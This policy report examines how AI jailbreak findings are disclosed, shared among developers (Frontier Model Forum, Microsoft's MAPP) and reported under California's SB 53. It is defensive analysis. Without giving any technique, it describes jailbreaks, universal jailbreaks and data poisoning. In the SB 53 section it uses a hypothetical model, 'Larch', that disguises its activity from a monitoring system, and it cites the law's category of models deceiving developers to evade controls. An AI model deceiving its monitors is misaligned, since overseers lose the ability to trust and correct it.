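None of this justifies hiding that somebody found a jailbreak, how serious it was or how long the repair took, since those facts mainly affect the developer's reputation. The agreements also restrain cautious researchers more than the people who worry developers most, because they bind only those who sign. A researcher who objects can post the jailbreak on X instead, as many do according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. They also cite critical comments about OpenAI's April contest on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, including one from a user who was interested but thought an NDA was too much to ask. A few comments are weak evidence of how many capable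 testers stay away.

Anthropic has warned that researchers without a legitimate, well-paid way to report a jailbreak might sell it on the black market. But the only one of the three programmes that allows publication is unpaid, and the other two require researchers to keep their findings confidential in return for payment.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise in which full prompts and harmful outputs would stay under the NDA, but researchers could describe their work "at a high level" once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. The agreements would also let researchers notify governments and send a jailbreak to every developer whose models it affects.

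This is a good division of the material, but "high level" needs a definition. Anthropic outlined the Fable 5 technique in one sentence, and one sentence is enough for a skilled reader to reproduce some jailbreaks. Before a repair, a safe public account would probably include the model, the broad type of harm, the severity and the date of the report, but not the technique. A general description of the technique could follow the repair.

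### How coordinated disclosure works in software

Barton-Cooper and Gleave take their model from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Since 1988 it has acted as a go-between for people who find software flaws and the companies that must fix them. CERT/CC describes the process roughly as follows:

1. A researcher reports a flaw privately. CERT/CC checks the report and decides whether to take the case.
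2. CERT/CC contacts the vendor and starts an embargo, an agreed period of secrecy that normally lasts 45 days.
3. The vendor develops a patch, with CERT/CC's help if necessary. Together they notify "downstream" vendors, whose products contain the same flawed code, and if possible give them the patch before the public hears of it. If the first vendor never answers, CERT/CC tries to warn the downstream vendors anyway.
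4. One or two weeks before publication, CERT/CC shows a draft advisory to the vendor and the researcher. The flaw also gets a CVE number, its entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities.
5. CERT/CC publishes the advisory, which explains the problem and how to fix it or limit the damage. The vendor and the researcher usually publish their own accounts.

The vendor can negotiate the publication date but cannot veto publication. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, publication goes ahead after 45 days whether or not a patch exists, with some exceptions. CERT/CC reasons that if nobody publishes responsibly, frustrated researchers will publish everything to force the vendor to act. It also tells researchers that they own the information and are "free to disclose it" themselves at any time, but it warns them to check whether they have already signed an NDA.

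Researchers can publish a flaw without publishing the means to exploit it. When CERT/CC introduced the 45-day rule in October 2000, it said it would continue to withhold exploit code, Government Technology reported at the time. CERT/CC still advises researchers who publish on their own to give users enough information to protect themselves, but not a full working demonstration. The compromise proposed for jailbreaks sets much the same limit.

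CERT/CC also addresses the problem of developers judging their own work. If a vendor disagrees with CERT/CC's assessment, CERT/CC publishes the vendor's statement alongside its own so that readers can see the disagreement.

### FLARE-AI and the proposed clearinghouse

On 1 July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre launched FLARE-AI, a free online tool that opened a route from AI researchers to CERT/CC (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). The tool grew out of the survey of 12 reporting systems by Longpre and colleagues. Recipients rarely pass reports on, so a conscientious researcher may have to tell a dozen organisations, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling in all the forms could take a day or more.

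With FLARE-AI, the researcher fills in one form. The first three questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which the tool does not accept. The answers determine which questions follow. Six fields are required, and a thorough report can run to about 30. The tool then produces a report in a standard, machine-readable format and suggests developers, government agencies, coordinators and incident databases that should receive it. The researcher chooses recipients from the list or just downloads the report.

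Reports for CERT/CC go to VINCE, its platform for handling vulnerabilities. Specialists at CERT/CC and in the institute's AI security team review them and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also issue CVE numbers and advisories. At launch, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Researchers who want the US cybersecurity agency CISA to act may need an extra step, because CISA accepts reports only through its own new platform after 17 November 2026, according to a notice on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*.

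Longpre and colleagues recognise that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI keeps no copies of reports, but every recipient still has one. FLARE-AI's list of suggested recipients includes databases that publish reports as well as organisations that keep them confidential, so a researcher who accepts every suggestion could send a working jailbreak prompt to a public database. Longpre and colleagues designed the standard format so that different recipients could get different versions. Software could therefore remove the prompt and the output from the databases' copies automatically.

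CERT/CC's practices are also poorly suited to weapons-relevant reports. It gives low priority to reports that come without a working demonstration or a proposed patch, and may decline them. For a CBRN jailbreak, the demonstration is the dangerous answer itself rather than the piece of code that would demonstrate a software flaw, and judging that answer takes a chemist or a biologist.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse for such cases. This independent organisation would take reports all year round from people whose identity it had checked, under the narrower kind of NDA. It would grade each jailbreak against a common standard, with outside specialists assessing the outputs. It would notify all the affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo, and help developers share repairs. After the embargo, it would help the researcher publish,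 pay a bounty from a fund that developers contribute to, and release statistics on the number of jailbreaks for each model, how serious they were and how long the repairs took.

This differs from the US government's Gold Eagle scheme, which handles flaws that people use AI to find in ordinary software, as the law firm Wiley explains in *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. It also differs from the CNAS proposal, which would give the work to government agencies. An independent body might appeal more to researchers who distrust governments, but it would rely on money from the companies whose models it grades. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that it securely host shared datasets for training classifiers, which would create something like the archive that FLARE-AI avoids. The clearinghouse need not keep every dangerous answer, though. Specialists could validate an answer on a secure system,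 and the clearinghouse could then keep their verdict and delete the answer.

### How long should an embargo last?

CERT/CC's 45-day period is based on the assumption that a vendor can fix the flaw and users can install the patch. Parts of this are easier for a jailbreak. Anthropic changed Fable 5's filters in under three weeks, though under unusual pressure. A developer that makes the repair on its own servers also doesn't have to wait for users to install it. For flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says it generally withholds full technical details for 30 days after a patch, so that users have time to install it.

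But the repair may not last. Research by one of the two critics found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. Xander Davies, whose team has tested safeguards with most of the leading developers, reports that they now take far more effort to defeat but that his team still broke every model it tried (Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*). Barton-Cooper and Gleave, however, reject Google's view that repairs must take a long time, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. So a developer may be able to block the reported jailbreak and similar ones quickly, and still have others left to find.

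Unlike most software flaws, a single jailbreak can also affect products from many companies. 0DIN (2026), Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, lists a low-severity jailbreak that worked on 18 models from seven makers. It dates the disclosure to 15 July 2025 and publication to 6 April 2026, almost nine months later. Several of those models, including Meta's Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's R1, have weights that anyone can download, and no one can recall the copies. Attackers can also practise on such models. A guest on CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* described jailbreaks that were found on small open-weight models and then worked on leading commercial ones.

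An embargo that ends only when every affected model is safe would therefore never end for many jailbreaks. Under its exceptions, CERT/CC tends to publish sooner when a threat is especially serious and later when the repair is especially hard. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could meet both conditions, so the exceptions don't settle when to publish it.

When CERT/CC publishes an unpatched software flaw, users can protect themselves by turning off a feature or disconnecting a machine. Ordinary users have no such defense against an unrepaired weapons jailbreak, and they can do nothing with a published prompt except misuse it. Only the developers, the companies that host the models and perhaps governments can act on it, and they can all be told in private. The deadline still matters because it puts pressure on a slow developer, but announcing that a serious jailbreak remains open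 after two months applies that pressure without revealing the prompt.

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* comes close to this position. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has treated universal jailbreaks like security flaws since August 2026. It tells the developer first, may warn others whose models could be affected, and generally publishes within 60 days unless both sides agree to wait and the developer is making a real effort. It may withhold details that would help someone produce CBRN materials, especially when the model has open weights. It may also withhold some of the prompts to test later whether the fix works.

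The length of the embargo should therefore depend on the audience and the material. Other affected developers should hear immediately, since any delay leaves their models exposed for no benefit. For the high-level account, a limit of 45 to 60 days looks reasonable, with an extension for a developer that can show progress. The prompt should stay private as long as it works on any widely used model, which may mean years for open-weight models. The weapons-relevant output should never be published. The 45 to 60 days are borrowed from software and from one evaluator's policy, and the clearinghouse's statistics on repair times would be a better basis.

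Anthropic sets disclosure deadlines for other companies, which makes the lack of one in its own CBRN programme hard to defend. For flaws it reports to them from January 2027, it aims to publish details after 30 days if the flaw is serious and 45 if it is not, or sooner if a patch appears. Those flaws don't include instructions for making a weapon, so Anthropic has good reason to keep more of a CBRN report secret, but that doesn't explain why even the existence of a repaired jailbreak should stay secret unless Anthropic consents to disclosure.

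Developers have to write the time limit into their agreements, because researchers cannot solve this problem by setting their own deadlines. Transluce, for example, makes an exception to its 60-day limit where it has signed a binding NDA.

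## Sharing flaws among companies: the Frontier Model Forum and Microsoft's partner programme

A researcher who signs a bounty agreement may not be free to warn a second developer about a jailbreak that affects both. The first developer can pass on the warning instead, and six of the largest developers have had an agreement to share such information since March 2025. Outsiders know little about how it works in practice. Microsoft has been giving security companies advance details of flaws in its software for much longer, and its record shows more clearly how such arrangements fail.

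### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. On 28 March 2025, the Forum reported in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about dangers specific to the most advanced models. The Forum had spent the previous year working out the scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers. It had also run a trial of sorts, helping to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse.

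The agreement covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws**, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who is behind them and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as a model's ability to help with CBRN weapons, to carry out cyberattacks or to act autonomously.

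The invented Larch report would fall into two of these categories. The tester's wording is a vulnerability, and the answer about the pathogen is evidence of a capability of concern.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which recipients may use shared information: detecting threats, training models more safely, planning for incidents, evaluating models, improving safeguards, doing safety research, writing internal safety policies, monitoring for misuse, and finding weaknesses in their own systems. Each purpose is limited to safety or security, so a company could use a jailbreak shared by a rival to train its own classifier, but not to win over the rival's customers.

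The legal arrangements matter because competitors who exchange information can be accused of collusion. The Forum says its legal and technical systems keep the exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. On 4 June 2026, its executive director told a House subcommittee that companies still need clear guidance on what competition and export-control law allows them to share, and asked for clarity on when information that a company volunteers to an agency might become public (Meserole 2026, in *The AI Security Landscape*). Eight days later, the Commerce Department used export-control powers against Fable 5.

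The Forum's public summaries leave out the rules that would matter most for a hazardous detail: who inside a member company may read a shared jailbreak, how long the company may keep it, and what happens to a company that leaks it. The summaries describe limits on recipients but none on the company that made the discovery. Amazon and Anthropic were both members when Amazon's chief executive took the Fable 5 jailbreak to the Treasury Secretary.

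### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Forum's 2026 brief argues that people confuse information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, and so design systems that do none of them well. Suppose Larch's developer belongs to the Forum. Sending the tester's wording to the other members so that they can check their own models is information sharing, which is continuous, usually voluntary and runs in several directions. If the failure meets a legal definition, the developer may also have to notify an authority. This is incident reporting, which follows a particular event and runs one way, from company to government. Meanwhile, the developer's engineers carry out incident response by changing the filter, with help from lawyers or outside investigators if necessary.

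The distinction between information sharing and incident reporting helps to decide who needs the hazardous detail, although the Forum doesn't use it that way. Engineers sharing information with each other have to include the wording, but an incident report usually doesn't need it. An authority needs the wording only if it intends to test something, and then it also needs a safe place to store the wording.

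The Forum warns against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. If telling a rival about a flaw could legally oblige a company to tell a regulator, companies will tell their rivals less. The Forum would also have companies report near misses and other early warnings through voluntary channels, and make reports compulsory only for events that meet a precise threshold.

The concern is reasonable. But the Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports, and under the division it prefers, governments would depend on those companies' goodwill for most early warnings. Sharing a flaw shouldn't create or remove a duty to report it. If the Larch failure is serious enough to report, the developer should report it whether or not it has told its competitors. A competitor that only receives the wording shouldn't have to report anything. The case is harder if the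 competitor tries the wording and finds that its own model fails too. A broad reporting law might then require it to report, so a cautious lawyer might advise against running the test.

### What the sharing has achieved

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* said that members had exchanged material in the categories covered, including "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts in biology and hacking, meaning questions with both legitimate and harmful uses. In May, it added that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. It gave no figures or examples of safeguards that a company changed as a result.

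The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, wrote of the agreement that "details on implementation and use are unclear". That assessment cites only the 2025 announcement. The two later updates describe the kind of material that members exchanged, which addresses part of the complaint, but outsiders still cannot tell how much they shared. As of 10 September 2026, the list in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* contained no further report on the sharing.

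In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about adversarial distillation. Adversarial distillation is training a model on the outputs of someone else's model, against the owner's terms of service. Meserole treats it as a security threat because the copy gains the original's abilities without its safeguards. It is also a commercial threat, so the companies' cooperation on it is weak evidence of how readily they would share an embarrassing jailbreak.

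The Forum could publish how many jailbreaks are shared each year, how many of them affect more than one company, and how long repairs typically take after notice. Figures for the whole group would give an attacker almost no help. They would also show whether the arrangement does the job of an outside clearinghouse.

The Forum's most visible product since then is a common way of rating jailbreaks. Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a first version that scores capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. These are close to the four axes of Anthropic's July draft. Ferreira (2026) covered the framework on 10 November in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The Forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings and is taking public comments until 21 December. A common scale would help members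 decide which findings to share first, but this one covers only hacking.

### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft usually releases its security patches on the second Tuesday of the month. Attackers can compare the old code with the new to work out which flaw a patch repairs. When it announced the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), Microsoft (2008) said that exploit code sometimes appeared within hours of a release. The programme gives makers of security software an early description of each flaw, so that their products can block attacks on customers who haven't yet installed the patch.

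Microsoft's partner programme shares details of flaws with companies on a need-to-know basis. Its current rules require a partner to sign an NDA, sell products that protect Microsoft's customers, and make no tools for attacking networks. The partner must also build its own protections from the data and report 30 days after each release on which flaws it covered. A partner that doesn't use the information can lose access to it. Trusted partners get details five days before each release, and a small invited group helps to test the guidance. Microsoft sometimes includes proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates a flaw but can be adapted by an attacker.

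The programme has come under suspicion three times, and the evidence differs greatly between the cases.

The 2012 case has the strongest evidence. On 13 March, Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows' remote desktop feature. Two days later it found public code that could crash unpatched machines, and the details appeared to match what it had given its partners (Wee, 2012, *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020*). In May, Microsoft expelled a Chinese firm, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, after determining that the firm had broken its NDA (Wee, 2012, *MAPP Update*). SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations* identifies the leaked material as the remote desktop code, but Microsoft declined to be more specific, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft partnership gives the boot to Chinese security firm*. The breach is therefore established,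 and its link to that code is very likely. The harm was probably modest, since the patch was already available when the code surfaced.

The 2021 case of the Exchange email servers is much less certain. Microsoft told its top tier of partners about a critical flaw around 18 February and released patches on 2 March. Over the last weekend of February, hackers whom Microsoft linked to the Chinese state greatly widened their attacks, which compromised more than 60,000 systems in all. People familiar with Microsoft's inquiry told Bloomberg, in a story carried by TechCentral, that it focused on at least two Chinese partners. But Schneier's *More on the Chinese Zero-Day Microsoft Exchange Hack* quotes an analysis that says investigators first detected the attacker on 5 and 6 January, weeks before Microsoft told the partners. A leak therefore cannot explain how the attacks began. It could explain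 why the attacker rushed to use the flaw before it was patched, though the attacker may simply have guessed that a patch was coming.

In 2025, the suspected leak concerned flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft notified partners of the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and saw the first attempts to exploit them on 7 July, according to Satter's Reuters report, *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*. The attackers breached more than 400 organisations, including the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* quotes Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys and discloses software flaws, calling a leak from the programme the "likeliest scenario".

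The dates suggest that a partner may have leaked the details, but the attackers could have had another source. A researcher had demonstrated the vulnerability at a hacking contest in Berlin in May, according to InnovationAus' *Chinese hackers may have found SharePoint flaws via alert*. Anyone following the contest therefore had a reason to look at SharePoint. Microsoft said it had "multiple working theories on the cause" and would not discuss its findings, Bloomberg reported in an article reprinted by Claims Journal (2025). The Chinese government denied involvement.

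### Partners with a duty to tell their government

Microsoft changed its partner programme's rules in July 2025 without publicly blaming any partner. It no longer gives proof-of-concept code to companies in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government. Microsoft first said these companies would get a general written description when the patch came out. Under the current rules, they can get general information six hours before the patch's release, while other new partners get fuller guidance 24 hours before. Previously, every new partner got 24 hours' notice.

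The change was aimed mainly at a 2021 Chinese law that requires companies and researchers to report vulnerabilities to a ministry within 48 hours of identifying them. Dakota Cary, a consultant who studies Chinese hacking, found that China's foreign intelligence service can see those reports, according to The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025). The article adds that 12 of 19 companies in the programme appear on public lists as "technical support units" for Chinese authorities.

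An NDA is a weak defence against such a law. Microsoft could punish DPTech for breaking its contract, but a firm that reports a flaw because its government demands it may have no lawful way to refuse, and expelling it would not undo the disclosure. Microsoft now requires every partner to declare any duty to report vulnerabilities to others, and limits what it shares accordingly. It did not expel the Chinese firms as a group, and its partner list in June 2026 still included Alibaba and Baidu. One reason to keep them is that their customers also run Microsoft software, and a weaker warning leaves those customers less protected. Chester Wisniewski of the security company Sophos gave Bloomberg another reason in 2021, saying that Microsoft also uses the programme to gather intelligence from partners in rival countries.

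The Forum fears that a legal duty to report would discourage companies from contributing, while Microsoft fears that such a duty would give a hostile government access to an exploit. An AI sharing scheme could adopt Microsoft's precaution by asking each member, before sending it a jailbreak, which authorities could compel it to hand over the details.

### Labels that depend on trust

Computer security teams commonly use the Traffic Light Protocol to label the information they share. The sender chooses the label from a set maintained by FIRST, an international association of such teams.

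| Label | Who may see it |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual people who receive it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and the organisation's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

A receiving body could label each part of a report separately. In the Larch case, it might send the pathogen answer to two named biologists as RED, and the jailbreak wording to the safeguard teams at affected companies as AMBER+STRICT. It could label an outline of the fix GREEN.

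The labels rely only on trust. They do not encrypt anything, create a legal obligation or override freedom of information laws. A recipient who ignores one risks only being excluded from future sharing, unless a separate contract adds a penalty. The labels work best among people who expect to need each other's warnings again. They mainly prevent honest mistakes, such as an engineer forwarding a prompt to a mailing list, and would not have stopped a partner that wanted to leak or one whose government demanded a copy.

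### How the risk grows with the number of recipients

If each recipient of a hazardous detail independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that none of *n* recipients leaks it is 0.99ⁿ. The chance of at least one leak is therefore 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Recipients | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 5 (the other members of the Forum, for a report from one of them) | 4.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
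| 81 (the partners in Microsoft's programme in 2021) | 56% |
| 100 | 63% |

These figures are for a single report. If five companies each received 20 jailbreaks a year, there would be 100 chances of a leak, and the risk of at least one leak over the year would again be 63%. A small group that shares many reports can therefore be as likely to have a leak as a large group that shares few.

The 1% figure is illustrative, and Microsoft's experience suggests that the real rate is hard to estimate. At 1% per partner per monthly release, 81 partners would produce nearly ten leaks a year. Microsoft confirmed a breach in only one of the three episodes described above, so either the true rate is far lower or most leaks go unnoticed. A partner that secretly gives a flaw to an intelligence service leaves little evidence for Microsoft to find. Bloomberg's sources said in 2021 that Microsoft had sometimes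 put watermarks (hidden identifying marks) in its code to trace leaks.

Real leaks are not independent either. Several partners may answer to the same ministry or store reports in the same software, so one order or break-in could expose them all. If ten recipients could leak only through a shared weakness, and that weakness had a 1% chance of causing a leak, the total risk would be 1% rather than the 9.6% expected from independent leaks. But differences in how likely recipients are to leak raise the risk. If 99 out of 100 recipients never leak and one is certain to, the average rate is still 1%, but a leak is guaranteed.

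This makes the choice of recipients more important than their number. If 20 partners each have a 1% chance of leaking and one more has a 20% chance, the risk of at least one leak is about 35%. Removing ten of the reliable partners reduces it to 28%, while removing the single risky one reduces it to 18%. Microsoft's 2025 restriction follows this logic by limiting only the partners under a known legal pressure.

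Each extra recipient adds risk, but a developer whose model has the flaw can use the information to protect all its users. Other developers gain little. Suppose a leak would do ten times as much harm as leaving one affected model unrepaired. If a new recipient has a 1% chance of leaking, it is worth telling when the chance that its model has the flaw is above 10%. If a leak would be 100 times worse, the sender should be certain that the model is affected. On these assumptions, a jailbreak for routine hacking tasks could go to many developers, but one that produces weapons instructions could go only to those that need it.

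The sender can often reduce the uncertainty by first trying the jailbreak on other companies' models, then notifying only the companies whose models it works on. But testing leaves the jailbreak's wording in the other company's logs, so the sender needs that company's agreement and a protected account.

Microsoft's partners need to keep most of their secrets only until customers install the patch. But the "jailbreak repositories" that Forum members share are a standing collection, and each new company with a copy gives somebody another place to steal all of it from.

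### Who is left out

Six companies can share a jailbreak quickly, but other developers need to know about it too. A smaller developer whose model has the same flaw isn't told through this channel, and it probably has fewer people to find the flaw. The Future of Life Institute found no publicly visible evidence that xAI, a large developer outside the Forum, systematically shares such information with other companies. Leaving developers out also weakens the members' own repairs, because an attacker who fails with one capable model can try another. Membership doesn't guarantee strong safeguards, however. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found wide differences among four leading models, and Google's was one of the two that failed.

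The case for including open-weight developers is weaker but still sound. A warning comes too late for copies that people have already downloaded, but it can help developers train the next version. Companies that host the current version can also add a filter. Meta, a Forum member, has released open-weight models, so excluding their developers as a class would make little sense.

Independent researchers supply jailbreaks but have no model to repair, so they do not need to read the Forum's collection, and admitting hundreds of them would raise the risk for little benefit. They lack a reliable way to report jailbreaks to companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that they have had to use personal contacts to reach the right teams at AI companies, which most researchers cannot do. A member that receives an outsider's jailbreak could send it to the other five under the agreement, which would partly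 make up for a bounty NDA that stops the researcher from doing so. But sharing is voluntary, and the Forum's public documents do not provide for telling the researcher whether it happened. A short receipt listing the companies notified would be enough, and it would reveal nothing about the technique except which companies it concerned.

In February 2026 the Forum announced a plan to widen access by piloting voluntary sharing with outside parties, starting with other frontier AI companies, and by building further channels with governments where needed. It also intends to distribute tools that are too hazardous to publish. In June, Meserole still described an agreement among the six members.

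Tiers like Microsoft's could be used to give newcomers access gradually. A small developer could start with general descriptions and receive the exact wording only when a test showed that its model was affected. It could earn earlier access by reporting what it had repaired. Microsoft publishes its entry requirements for security companies, but the Forum's announcements of its pilot give no such requirements for AI developers.

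## California's law on critical safety incidents

Members of the Frontier Model Forum choose what to share with one another, but California requires developers of the most powerful models to report certain failures to the state. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on 29 September 2025, applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some of its duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also responds to wildfires and earthquakes.

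### What developers must report

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. In the first two, a person dies or is injured because someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, or because a developer loses control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

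The fourth kind of incident occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. No one has to be harmed for the incident to qualify, but deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Most near misses therefore fall outside the law. The answer in the Larch report could help someone build a weapon, but nobody used it, so Larch's developer would have no duty to tell the state. Developers would also have no duty to report most jailbreaks that outside researchers find. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, and California did not treat that breach as reportable either.

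The definition of catastrophic risk includes a version of the uplift test. It excludes risks from information that is already public in substantially similar form, if the public source is something "other than a foundation model". This condition prevents developers with a shared flaw from citing one another's models as public sources, which Anthropic's draft severity scale would allow.

### From the developer to the state

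Suppose Larch's developer also uses Larch to write code inside the company. On 2 March 2027, engineers discover that Larch has been disguising its activity from a monitoring system, seriously enough to meet the fourth definition. The developer has 15 days, until 17 March, to report it. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which could be a police force rather than the Office.

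The report has to cover four items:

1. The date of the incident.
2. The reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident.
3. "A short and plain statement" describing it.
4. Whether it was associated with internal use of the model.

SB 53 does not require a report to include prompts, outputs, logs, the cause or the fix. It doesn't list the model's name and version either, though a plain statement of the incident would normally give them. The four items are a minimum, so the Office could ask for more and a developer could volunteer more.

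A hazardous detail is most likely to appear in the second item. To show that a model gave "expert-level" help with a weapon, a developer has to explain what made the answer expert, and an engineer working against a deadline might paste in the answer itself. An instruction on the form to state the conclusion and leave out the evidence would prevent most such accidents.

Developers file through an online portal. According to Cal OES's page about the portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, members of the public can also use it, and everyone can submit reports confidentially. Large developers must also submit summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, and the portal accepts these too. Officials must review incident reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the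 public.

Employees who believe their company is creating a catastrophic danger can go to the state's Attorney General instead, and SB 53 protects them from retaliation. The law sets no standard form for these disclosures. An employee who expects the company to deny the danger has good reason to attach far more than a short and plain statement, so the most hazardous details may reach the state through these disclosures.

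### Who may read the report

The public cannot obtain an incident report by requesting it. The law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), exempts incident reports "submitted to the Office of Emergency Services" from the California Public Records Act. It also exempts employees' reports and the internal-use summaries. A 24-hour warning to a city police force does not clearly fit the wording for incident reports, so the police might need another exemption to keep it private.

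Officials have much more freedom to share reports within government. The Office or the Attorney General may send an incident report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security, but after doing so they may still send the whole report. SB 53 does not require them to record a reason, cut anything out or get a promise of secrecy from the recipient. Once a copy reaches a federal agency, federal disclosure law applies to it.

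The list of recipients does not include other AI developers. If Larch's way of hiding from its monitor would also work for a competitor's model, the provision gives the Office no way to warn the competitor. Larch's developer could warn the competitor through an industry agreement, if it belonged to one.

SB 53 allows only staff with a specific need to know to see "any reports related to internal use of frontier models", and it requires the Office to protect those reports from access by anyone else. This rule follows a sentence about the regular risk summaries and may cover only those. On a broader reading, it also covers an incident report whose fourth item is marked "yes", which would include the one about Larch's coding work.

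On either reading, the need-to-know rule protects the wrong reports if the aim is to contain hazardous details, because it covers only reports about internal use. Suppose Larch had given a member of the public an answer that contributed to a chemical attack. That report could contain far more dangerous material than the one about the monitor, but the rule would not apply to it. For such reports, SB 53 sets no classification levels or redaction procedure. The Office can write its own rules and may already have done so, but its page about the portal describes none.

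### Published documents have a stricter rule

Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, and every developer covered by SB 53 must publish a transparency report with each new model. A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the original text for five years, so the text should still exist if the Attorney General later suspects that a public safety redaction hid an embarrassing test result.

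Incident reports have no such safeguard, so a developer that leaves the method out of its short statement does not have to mention the omission or keep the material. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. That would stop the developer from calling Larch's deception a software glitch, but its statement could be accurate and still leave out a great deal.

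Extending the stricter rule to incident reports would take little work. The Larch report could include a line such as "Method withheld for public safety; logs held until March 2032". Officials would learn that the evidence existed without having to store it.

### Publishing counts

From 1 January 2027, the Office must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must contain nothing that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. As of August 2026, its entry in the State of California's list of required agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gave due dates up to 2038 and showed nothing filed. California does not appear to have published a count of incident reports yet, so outsiders can't tell how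 many the Office has received, if any.

SB 53 specifies what the annual report must leave out, but not how to prepare it. A sensible method would be to redact incident reports before aggregating them. A few people with a need to know would read the full Larch report and turn it into a short record: deception, first quarter of 2027, internal use, repaired. The staff who compile the statistics would receive only that record. If the Office instead put full reports into a shared database and removed the details just before publication, everyone with access to the database could read those details until then.

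However, analysts can count only what the first readers recorded. If models at three companies deceived their monitors in the same way and nobody coded the method, analysts would see three cases of deception but no sign of a common cause. A neutral code such as "method 7", with the key held by the first readers, would let analysts link the cases without revealing the method.

Published data may still reveal too much after names and prompts are removed. Suppose the Office publishes counts by month and type, and lists three deception incidents for March 2027. Larch's developer filed two of those reports, so it learns that someone else filed the third. Few companies train models large enough to fall under SB 53, and if one of them suddenly withdrew a model in March, Larch's developer can make a good guess at who filed it.

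The Office could publish less, at some cost to everyone else who wants to learn from the figures:

| What the Office publishes | What a company that filed two reports learns |
|---|---|
| Three cases of deception in March | There was one other report, and it concerned deception in March |
| Three cases of deception in 2027 | There was one other report of deception at some point in the year |
| Three critical safety incidents in 2027 | There was one other report of some kind |
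| Fewer than five critical safety incidents in 2027 | There were between zero and two other reports |

Hiding small numbers works only if readers cannot calculate them from the rest. If the Office leaves out the figure for deception but publishes a total of 12 incidents, and the other categories add up to nine, readers can work out that the missing figure is three. To prevent this, the Office would also have to hide the total or a second category.

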